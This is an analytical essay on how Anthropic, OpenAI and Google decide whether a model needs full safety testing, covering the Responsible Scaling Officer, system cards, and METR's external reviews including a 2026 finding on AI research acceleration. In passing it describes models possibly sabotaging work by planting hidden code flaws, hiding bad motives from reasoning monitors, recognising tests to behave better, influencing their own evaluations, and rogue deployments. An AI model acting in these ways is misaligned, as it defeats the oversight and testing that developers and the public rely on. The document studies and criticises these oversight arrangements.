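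The officer's authority to interpret the policy adds to the problem. Under version 2.2, the company followed the officer's or the chief executive's reading of ambiguous wording, so an employee who complained that the officer had misread the fourfold condition could lose. Version 3.4 omits both that rule and a promise to clarify ambiguous wording in the next update, but the officer still has to judge what the policy means, and phrases like "significantly more capable" require more of these judgements.

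### The case for a senior insider

There is still a good argument for giving the post to someone like Kaplan, because a chief science officer hears about odd results early and can tell which ones matter. An outsider might not hear that a virology score had jumped, and might need weeks to understand why.

The officer's standing in the company also matters, because a full assessment can delay a product that hundreds of people have worked on. If a compliance manager four levels below the chief executive ordered one, the product team might appeal to the manager's superiors, or promise the tests and then delay them. The team would be less likely to try either with a co-founder. Since the listing, a founder in the post would also have one of the seven votes in Founder LLC, which would make the officer difficult to sideline.

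But I expect these advantages to matter most when the officer wants a test. They don't help when the officer is busy, optimistic or wrong, and seniority makes the officer harder to contradict. The evaluator in the example would have to tell one of the most powerful people in the company that the explanation about leaked questions was too convenient.

Anthropic could keep a senior officer to order full testing and have someone more independent review the cases where the officer didn't order it. Banks and insurers organise risk management in a similar way.

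### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies the banks' approach to AI companies. Research and product teams are responsible for the risks their work creates. Specialist risk and compliance staff advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of management. Schuett argues that this arrangement could reveal risks that everyone assumes someone else is watching, and could help the board oversee management.

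The RSO interprets the policy, checks that it has enough resources and handles complaints, so the role belongs mostly with the risk and compliance staff, while the chief science officer's belongs with the researchers. These two groups are supposed to challenge each other, but a person who holds both posts has to challenge their own judgment. Separating the posts would have given Model D's evaluator a risk officer who had no part in building the model, though a separate officer would lack some of the knowledge and standing that make a senior scientist effective.

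In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues for internal auditors who would assess whether a company's risk management works, not just whether staff followed procedures. The auditors could also give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

The main gain for a company like Anthropic would be that auditors could choose what to examine without waiting for a Risk Report or a complaint. Each month, they could check the models that had not been fully tested for sharp rises in individual scores, and ask the officer about any they found. In Model D's case, they would have seen the jump from 45% to 70% and asked for evidence that the questions had leaked. Staff could have checked this by writing new questions, which would take days, while a full assessment takes a month. If the officer had refused, the auditors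 could have gone to the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members are not founders.

The auditors would tell the people who already have the power to order the tests that there is a reason to use it. The auditors would not order the tests themselves, so the board would still have to act.

Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability. Finding able auditors may be the hardest of these problems to overcome in AI. An ordinary corporate auditor would have little idea whether 70% on a virology test was alarming, and the people who would know mostly work on evaluations, either at the company or for organisations that depend on its cooperation. Timing is also a problem, because at Anthropic's pace of releases even a monthly audit would sometimes find a missed test after the launch.

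## How have companies decided in practice whether a model needed full testing?

None of Anthropic's published explanations of its release decisions from May 2025 to February 2026 records the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) using the power to order a full assessment. The company published seven system cards in that time. It ran the full tests on its new flagship models and mostly automated tests on the rest. At OpenAI and Google, the public disputes were about a launch date and what counts as a "frontier" or "experimental" model.

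### Anthropic's seven system cards

The table shows how Anthropic explained each release. The last column lists the people who chose the model's safety level. Anthropic did not say who decided which tests to run.

| Model | "Notably more capable"? | Tests | Who set the safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Not stated | Full, including trials with people | Chief executive and RSO |
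| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | No | Automated only | Nobody named |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | No | Broad automated tests | RSO oversaw the decision |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Not mentioned | Automated only | Nobody named |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Not stated | Full, including trials with people | Chief executive and RSO |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Not stated | Full, including trials with people | Chief executive and RSO |
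| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Not stated | Preliminary assessment with automated tests | Nobody named |

In the simplest case, Anthropic's policy required no new tests of Opus 4.1 because the model met neither fixed condition when compared with Opus 4, according to the company's *System Card Addendum* (2025). Anthropic still ran automated tests to track progress and check its assumptions about safety. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, thezvi also points out that this testing was optional. Staff skipped uplift trials, expert sessions, the staff survey and new testing by government partners. The two models scored about the same. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, against 16 for Opus 4, and scored 0.67 on a long virology task, against 0.72.

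Anthropic published no Effective Compute figure for Opus 4.1, so outsiders can't check that the gain was less than fourfold, though the similar scores make the claim easy to believe.

Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 improved substantially on its earlier models in areas such as reasoning and mathematics, but concluded that it was not notably more capable under the policy's definition. Staff again did more than the policy required, running automated tests for weapons, hacking and autonomy, including on versions of the model without refusal training. Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.1 on many of these tests, so Anthropic gave it the same ASL-3 safeguards.

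An officer might have wanted a full assessment of a model like this one. It was clearly better than its predecessors, it fell below the fixed conditions, and it came out only four months after Opus 4. In the system card, Anthropic quoted the two conditions and then the sentence saying that a model below them needs no further testing. It put an ellipsis between them, apparently in place of the text that gave the officer discretion. The omission is probably innocent, since there was little reason to quote a power that nobody had used. But a reader who knew the policy only from the card would not have learned that anyone could have asked for more testing.

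For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic reasoned from the model's size and did not mention the two conditions. Haiku is its small, fast class, so staff ran automated tests to confirm that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on one virology task, well above the 0.60 of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. On a second task it scored 0.17, against Sonnet 4's 0.58. Anthropic decided that the results as a whole were good enough for ASL-2. It wrote that "our evaluations determined" this, but someone had to judge how much the first virology score mattered.

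### What led to the full assessments?

Anthropic said that Opus 4.5 warranted a comprehensive assessment because it had performed strongly across many evaluations. Strong performance is not one of the conditions in the policy. The explanation could refer to a fourfold gain in Effective Compute, an order from the officer, or a general view that a new flagship model should be fully tested.

Timing may be a simpler explanation for the full tests. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and was already correcting the Opus 4.5 system card on 24 November, six months and two days later. By then, the six-month condition had probably made the full tests compulsory, or was about to.

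Elapsed time can't explain the full testing of Opus 4.6, which followed less than three months after Opus 4.5. Anthropic again cited strong performance. Either the model had made a fourfold gain or someone chose to run full tests that weren't required. The published scores don't show which. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, the score rose from 37.6% to 68.8%, while on a standard set of software problems it went from 80.9% to 80.8%. A weighted average could have been above or below the threshold, depending on the weights.

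Opus 4.6 is therefore the most likely case of the RSO using the discretionary power, but that is a guess from the dates. Anthropic may have planned a full assessment from the start. I think this is the most natural reading of the whole series, because a model's place in the product range predicts quite well which tests it got. Each major new Opus model got the full set, but Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and the small Opus 4.1 update did not.

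This practice is sensible as long as the cheaper models are weaker. Sonnet 4.6 was nearly an exception. Anthropic gave it only a preliminary assessment because it generally scored below Opus 4.6, which had just been through the full tests. But Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, and it passed most of the scores Anthropic used as early warnings for automated AI research. Anthropic responded by applying the safeguards for its automated AI research threshold to both models, although it believed neither had crossed it.

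### What the longer tests added

The full assessment of Opus 4.5 found an improvement in biology that the automated tests had barely detected. On Anthropic's automated biology tasks, the model did as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, or slightly better. In an uplift trial with experts, it was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models. Participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, though the remaining errors would still have ruined their protocols. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but said this was less clear than it would like.

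With Opus 4.6, the automated scores and the trial results disagreed in the opposite direction. The model beat Opus 4.5 on the automated biology tasks, but trial participants who used it did slightly worse than those who had used Opus 4.5. These trials tend to be small, so a slight difference may be due to chance. Even so, automated scores predicted the trial results poorly for two models in a row.

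This weakens the case for relying on automated tests for a model like Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had good grounds for thinking that Sonnet 4.5 was not much better than Opus 4.1 at biology, but similar automated evidence would have supported the same view of Opus 4.5. A trial with people might have shown that Sonnet 4.5 was also more helpful than expected from its scores, or it might have found no such difference.

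A quick check with standard tools could also underestimate a model's abilities. In one test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set of supporting software as with Anthropic's standard one.

### The lapses of the first year

Anthropic also reported weak elicitation as a lapse in its first year under the policy. Other lapses included finishing a round of evaluations three days late and not designing tests in one domain around the required safety margin.

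Anthropic said that staff had disclosed the missing techniques in the internal Capability Report, so anyone who read the report could have asked for the missing runs before accepting its conclusions. The company thought there was little risk that the tests had seriously understated the model's abilities, and it began to keep a systematic list of such gaps.

Staff had used rough predictions and their observations so far instead of the safety margin. Anthropic considered this acceptable while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative estimates later. A margin matters most when ability jumps suddenly, which is also when rough extrapolation is least reliable.

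Anthropic staff missed the deadline for one round of testing by three days because they decided that better elicitation was worth the delay. That delay is trivial, and I would rather have the better tests. But a company that can quietly extend a deadline for a good reason can also extend it for a bad one, and the public learned of this case only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

### When the tests could no longer settle the question

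In late 2025, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which staff could easily rule this out, so Anthropic also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily for their views. None thought it could fully replace a junior researcher or engineer. Anthropic expected it to struggle both to stay coherent over several weeks of work and to collaborate as a junior colleague would.

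The main evidence for Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. All of them said the model could not do the whole job with current or near-future tools, but some thought it might already be close with powerful enough supporting software. Anthropic therefore admitted in February 2026 that its judgements about the threshold were "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic chose to meet the threshold's requirements without first settling whether a model had crossed it. The policy required any model that crossed the threshold to have ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from its misaligned goals were acceptably low. Anthropic already had the security, and its promised sabotage reports on stronger models would supply the written case. It explained in the Opus 4.5 card that it could then comply with the policy without making difficult calls about borderline models.

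I find this more reassuring than the surveys. Heavy users know a model's weaknesses, but they also work for a company that would face extra obligations if they said yes. Once Anthropic had accepted those obligations in advance, it had less to gain from a convenient answer. The approach only works when the extra safeguards are practical, because a company could not commit in advance to a security standard it did not yet know how to meet.

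Since version 3.0 replaced the fixed conditions, Anthropic has usually compared a new model with the strongest one it has already assessed. In 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. It later judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release at the time.

These comparisons are easier to make than an estimate of Effective Compute, but they cover only capability, and a weaker model can be more likely to misbehave than a stronger one. Anthropic placed Sonnet 5 behind its frontier too, but rated its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

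### GPT-4o and the launch party

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The company ran the tests but squeezed them into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

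Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was squeezed and that this was "not the best way to do it". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

In April, OpenAI's preparedness team agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the evaluations turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

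The fallback was a good idea because a bad result could have led to a change in the product without moving the launch date. It would have been much less useful for an ambiguous result that called for another week of tests. The preparedness team also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group beforehand that it would have little time to analyse the results. The group had formal authority to recommend changes, but the launch date limited how many questions it could ask.

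OpenAI launched GPT-4o on schedule and said it would allow more time in future. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch. According to the card, more than 100 external red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked from early March to late June, continuing after the model's public release.

The employees who objected had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in their account suggests that the hurried tests missed a catastrophic danger. They complained that leaders had treated the result as a formality. The launch date had determined how much testing the model got, and the same schedule would have been far more dangerous with a model near a threshold.

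Time pressure can also make the tests worse. While evaluating Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff used the model to fix faults in the software used to test it and to analyse the results, partly because they were in a hurry. Anthropic warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand, which could let a model with dangerous goals of its own influence the tests meant to catch it. It thought the risk was small because it had found no sign that Opus 4.6 had such goals.

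### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A company spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get its own card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that system cards were the industry's main tool for describing companies' safety testing, and that they were voluntary. But TechCrunch noted that in a blog post before the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI had called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that the model's better performance made a report more important, because more sophisticated models can pose greater risks.

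Woodside's argument has some merit, since GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming. But GPT-4.1 was not the company's strongest model, and it might have added little danger if OpenAI had already tested a stronger one thoroughly. Anthropic made the same argument for Haiku 4.5, but it published the scores behind its comparison. OpenAI asked the public to accept its label and its conclusion without such scores.

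OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, but it may have run dangerous-capability evaluations without publishing the results. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated the day after the model's launch, automatically covers every frontier model the company plans to release. The word "frontier" can therefore affect whether OpenAI tests a model as well as whether it publishes a report. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but OpenAI did not say who decided this or what definition they used.

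CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, an outside company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, then found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. A capability ranking would not have shown this problem.

In May, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It also promised to publish its internal safety evaluations more often and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub for them, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. In results made public around that time, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongREJECT, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), behind models such as o3. It scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*.

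The critics got more published data, but not quite what they had asked for. Jailbreak scores measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, not how much its answers would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI still held that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model, so it would have been hard to argue that the model was behind the frontier. Google published the model card, its name for a system card, only in mid-April. It gave as its reason that the first release was experimental, and said that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

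Critics objected that members of the public were already using the model. When Google published the model card, they also complained that it had too little detail to show whether Google had followed its own Frontier Safety Framework. TechCrunch counted Google among several leading developers whose reporting standards had recently slipped.

An experimental label is a fair reason to limit a model to a few trusted testers while evaluations continue, but a poor reason to delay publishing the evidence once the model is open to the public, because the label does not deter misuse. As with GPT-4.1, the dispute was about publication, and the card's late release does not establish whether the tests were also late.

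### Decisions that leave no trace

The public record overrepresents models that companies chose to write about. Anthropic's rule did not require it to test Opus 4.1. If it had skipped the tests, outsiders would have had no scores with which to judge that decision. A company that skipped the tests and said nothing would have attracted less scrutiny than Anthropic did by publishing.

All seven of Anthropic's cards also describe new models, although the old policy covered existing ones as well. If the officer ever considered ordering a full assessment of a finished model that had gained better tools, there is probably no record of it in these cards. The cards probably also leave out any case in which an engineer asked for a full assessment and was turned down, or in which the officer got extra tests by asking informally, without using the formal power.

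A published test result may come from a different version of a model than the one released. Developers save many versions during training, and these can differ in their dangerous capabilities. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic cautiously counted the highest score that any version had achieved. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI drew criticism in December 2024 for a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version than the one it had released. Readers could not tell from the report how the released version would have scored.

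## What can outside reviewers do that an internal officer cannot?

An outside reviewer can tell the public that a company's evidence is too weak to support its conclusion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) cannot do this as credibly, because the officer works for the company and helps approve its Risk Reports. But a reviewer sees only what the company shares, usually after people have started using the model. Anthropic's policy also does not let a reviewer order a test or stop a release.

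Most of the practical experience with outside review comes from METR, the non-profit evaluator that also examined Claude Mythos 5.1. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments at least five times since October 2025. The table compares a reviewer like METR with the internal officer.

| | Anthropic's officer | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The officer alone, until February 2026 | Usually Anthropic, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review |
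| Access to evidence | Can ask colleagues about any model, at any time | Whatever Anthropic agrees to share, which has sometimes been a great deal |
| Timing | Before release, or even during training | Usually after release |
| Expertise | Knows the models and the staff | Knows how tests can mislead, and can compare companies |
| Independence | An employee, and so far a co-founder | No financial stake, but relies on companies for access |
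| Power over tests and releases | Could order the full tests until February 2026, and still approves relevant releases | Can recommend tests and publish criticism |

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must complete an external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it crosses the threshold for automated research, which roughly means AI can replace the company's researchers or has doubled the pace of progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

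The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so the RSO keeps a small power to bring in outsiders. That power applies only once Anthropic has concluded that a model is highly capable. Anthropic had not announced such a conclusion before November 2026, so this rule probably didn't require any of METR's earlier reviews.

The rule also does not cover biology. If Anthropic built a model that could substitute for a world-leading weapons specialist and redacted most of the evidence, it would not have to call in a reviewer unless the model had also crossed the research threshold.

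Since April 2026 the trust has been able to fill this gap by requesting a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, subject to the trust's approval. This is the only route in the policy that does not depend on the company's managers, although the trustees still have to suspect that something is wrong.

The formal review starts late. Once the chief executive and the RSO have approved the Risk Report, Anthropic gives it to the board and the trust. It sends the report to the reviewers within a week of that and asks them to publish comments within 30 days. If the directors received a report on 1 March, the reviewers might get it on 8 March and publish on 7 April, when some of the models could already have been on sale for months. Anthropic hopes the review will eventually be finished before the board and the trust consider the report. It also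 usually asks trusted outsiders for informal comments while drafting the report, when their comments could do the most good.

Once the review begins, Anthropic promises to withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must know how evaluations can mislead, for example when a model behaves well because it thinks it is in training. They should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation.

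The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic does not promise to follow or reply to those recommendations. A reviewer who wants another test has to persuade the company to run it or embarrass the company into doing so.

### What METR's early reviews changed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first in the series. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code to help future models.

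Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a critique by its own stress-testing team, and let METR interview important employees. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked how Anthropic had calculated the gain in effective compute between models and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An internal officer could ask the same questions, but colleagues might be reluctant to admit to the officer that somebody had complained.

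METR agreed the risk was low but found weaknesses in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had written that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably manage hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as a system that ran 1,000 attempts and took the most common answer. An officer might want a full assessment to close this kind of elicitation gap. METR did not think the gap mattered much here, because the method was impractical and hour-long tasks were still far below the level needed for serious sabotage.

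METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden motives. Anthropic relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so staff reading that reasoning would notice a dangerous goal. METR replied that a model might act on simple bad motives without writing them down. It considered this unlikely for Opus 4 but thought Anthropic's tests could have missed it.

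The review also improved the report before the public saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the old ones than the totals show. METR judged the redactions small and reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some of the evidence it had removed.

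METR's next review, in March 2026, covered the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. As before, METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found parts of the argument weak. It worried that the model might have recognised some of the tests and therefore behaved better. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

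METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Nobody can have that evidence before a launch, so an officer must decide without it whether a model needs more tests. A reviewer who finished before the launch would presumably have been more worried.

The criticism was harsher by May, when METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. That section relied heavily on the survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that the survey was little help in judging the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in the report. It accepted the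 conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a field.

Anthropic had already run the full assessment of Opus 4.6, and the chief executive and the RSO had accepted weak evidence on this threshold, so an officer's order for full testing would not have fixed this problem. Someone also has to judge whether the tests are good, and METR was better placed to do that than the people who had approved them.

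METR also warned in May that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced the researchers. Six months later, this possibility was the main question about the company's safety policy.

### Four companies at once

METR can also assess several companies, while an internal officer's knowledge of competitors is normally limited to what they publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents their own staff used. METR studied the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control.

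This exercise covered models in internal use during a set period, 16 February to 16 March, so it did not have to wait for a launch. METR reported that, apart from the removals it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Participation was voluntary, however, and companies could withdraw without the public knowing. Readers therefore can't be sure whether another company joined and then dropped out. A company with worrying results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the published assessments may make the industry look better than it is.

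### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two, and so had not reached the research threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that it was less confident in this rating, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

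Earlier in the year, Anthropic had invited METR to examine the question. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and gave METR far more access than a normal review does. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Two of the company's best-informed researchers on the subject met with METR often and gathered data for it.

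There were still limits. The interviews had an agreed scope that excluded especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its clearest published evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

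The unreleased models affected that estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. With these models included, the record does not fit a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old rate. As thezvi pointed out, someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that explanation. Only employees and a reviewer with this much access could have known that it did not fit.

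METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reported its best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Employees' own estimates were far higher, with users of the most capable internal model saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. If that were a good measure of research pace, the company should have advanced much more than twice as fast. METR found these answers hard to interpret, as it had in May, and gave more weight to other evidence.

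### A factor of 1.97

On 5 November METR published this investigation alongside a separate review of the August Risk Report's chapter on automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning.

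The disagreement was partly about a small difference in one number. Zinner (2026) explained in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Anthropic's public statement, "less than a factor of 2", was therefore true on those figures, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes two years of progress in about 371 days, which is less than a week over the year that the threshold allows, and no one can measure AI progress that precisely.

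A doubling would not have settled the question, because the increase must also be large compared with what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace, and its actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. On this simple calculation, the threshold has not been reached.

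Calculations like this may help explain why people with the same data disagreed. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models of 15 July had not crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the later investigation and thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

METR had less at stake in the answer than the RSO and the chief executive did, and it could tell the public how close the figure was. It did not have better information, since the two officials had access to the private figures in August. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identified McCandlish as the company's RSO, so he had apparently returned to the post that Jared Kaplan took over in 2024.

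METR's independence has some limits. NDTV reported that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It needs their goodwill to do another investigation like this one. Its November findings show that it is willing to contradict a company in public. But this was not an especially hard test, since some investors may have been pleased to learn that Anthropic was moving twice as fast.

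### What the share filing said

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares, and it revised the same passage of its prospectus twice in about two weeks. Zinner compared the versions:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
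| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the last of these statements on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two documents are compatible, because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. This is sensible, because benchmark scores lag research productivity by some months, and a company that waited for them would adopt its safeguards too late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark trend, and Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind or say how much faster it expected to move.

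METR had published its findings five days before the filing, but the timing doesn't prove that they forced Anthropic to say what it did. Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, and it knew what METR was likely to say. It may also have had legal advice about what to tell investors. Still, METR's report would at least have made a more reassuring statement hard to defend.

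Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An employee or customer who followed the company's safety publications but not its share filings could easily have missed the news.

### Does the finding make a review compulsory?

The filing probably means that the next Risk Report must have an external review, but Anthropic could argue otherwise. A review is required when a report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic has said that the company met the threshold, but not that any existing model did. If only future models count, a report published this winter could cover every current model without requiring a review.

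That reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's wording of the threshold. One of the threshold's two halves concerns the pace of progress, which is a fact about a company or an industry rather than a single model. If meeting that half did not make any model highly capable, it could never lead to a compulsory review. Anthropic also states that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models. As the officer who interprets the policy, McCandlish may have to decide whether outsiders review a report that he must also approve.

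Another condition is that the report be significantly redacted. This seems likely, because the case for the finding depends on forecasts that Anthropic has so far kept private. If the company published them, readers could assess the finding themselves and would have less need for a reviewer.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic's list of what it plans to do at this threshold includes Risk Reports "subject to external review" by a disinterested expert. The list does not mention redactions, but according to a footnote, it only summarises commitments made in other places, so it can't create a stronger duty.

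The rule covers Risk Reports but not the analyses of individual models that Anthropic publishes between them. The last Risk Report came out on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could publish an analysis of its acceleration before then without a compulsory review. The trust could request a review of the Risk Report in any case, and after this finding it very likely will.

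### What readers could not check

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but had to leave out much of the reasoning behind them.

The missing material included the forecasts for future models, so readers cannot tell how strong the basis for Anthropic's own finding is. Anthropic also removed most of the explanation for the 80% estimate. And it removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR said it had found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but that it had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information. Without the analysis, an outside expert can't look for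 a bottleneck that METR missed.

METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than redacting material without telling readers, but METR still warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

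McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was describing.

Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than most companies do, because a description of exactly how AI speeds up research would be valuable to a reckless competitor. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which details it removed for which reason. It would help if a second reviewer, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the full report and say whether METR's conclusions follow. thezvi favoured the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress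 subpoena Anthropic, which might let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

The redactions also reduced what an outsider can add to an internal officer's work. In October 2025, readers could follow most of METR's argument and judge it for themselves. In November 2026, they mainly learned that a second group of experts, with fewer conflicts of interest, had seen the private data and reached a more worrying conclusion. I think that is still quite valuable, but readers have to trust the conclusion because they can't check it themselves.

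### Can government institutes demand a test?

Government testers have also worked with the main developers, but largely when the companies let them. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) helped test ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to carry out tasks for users. OpenAI treated it as High risk in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The institute's work made the product safer, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

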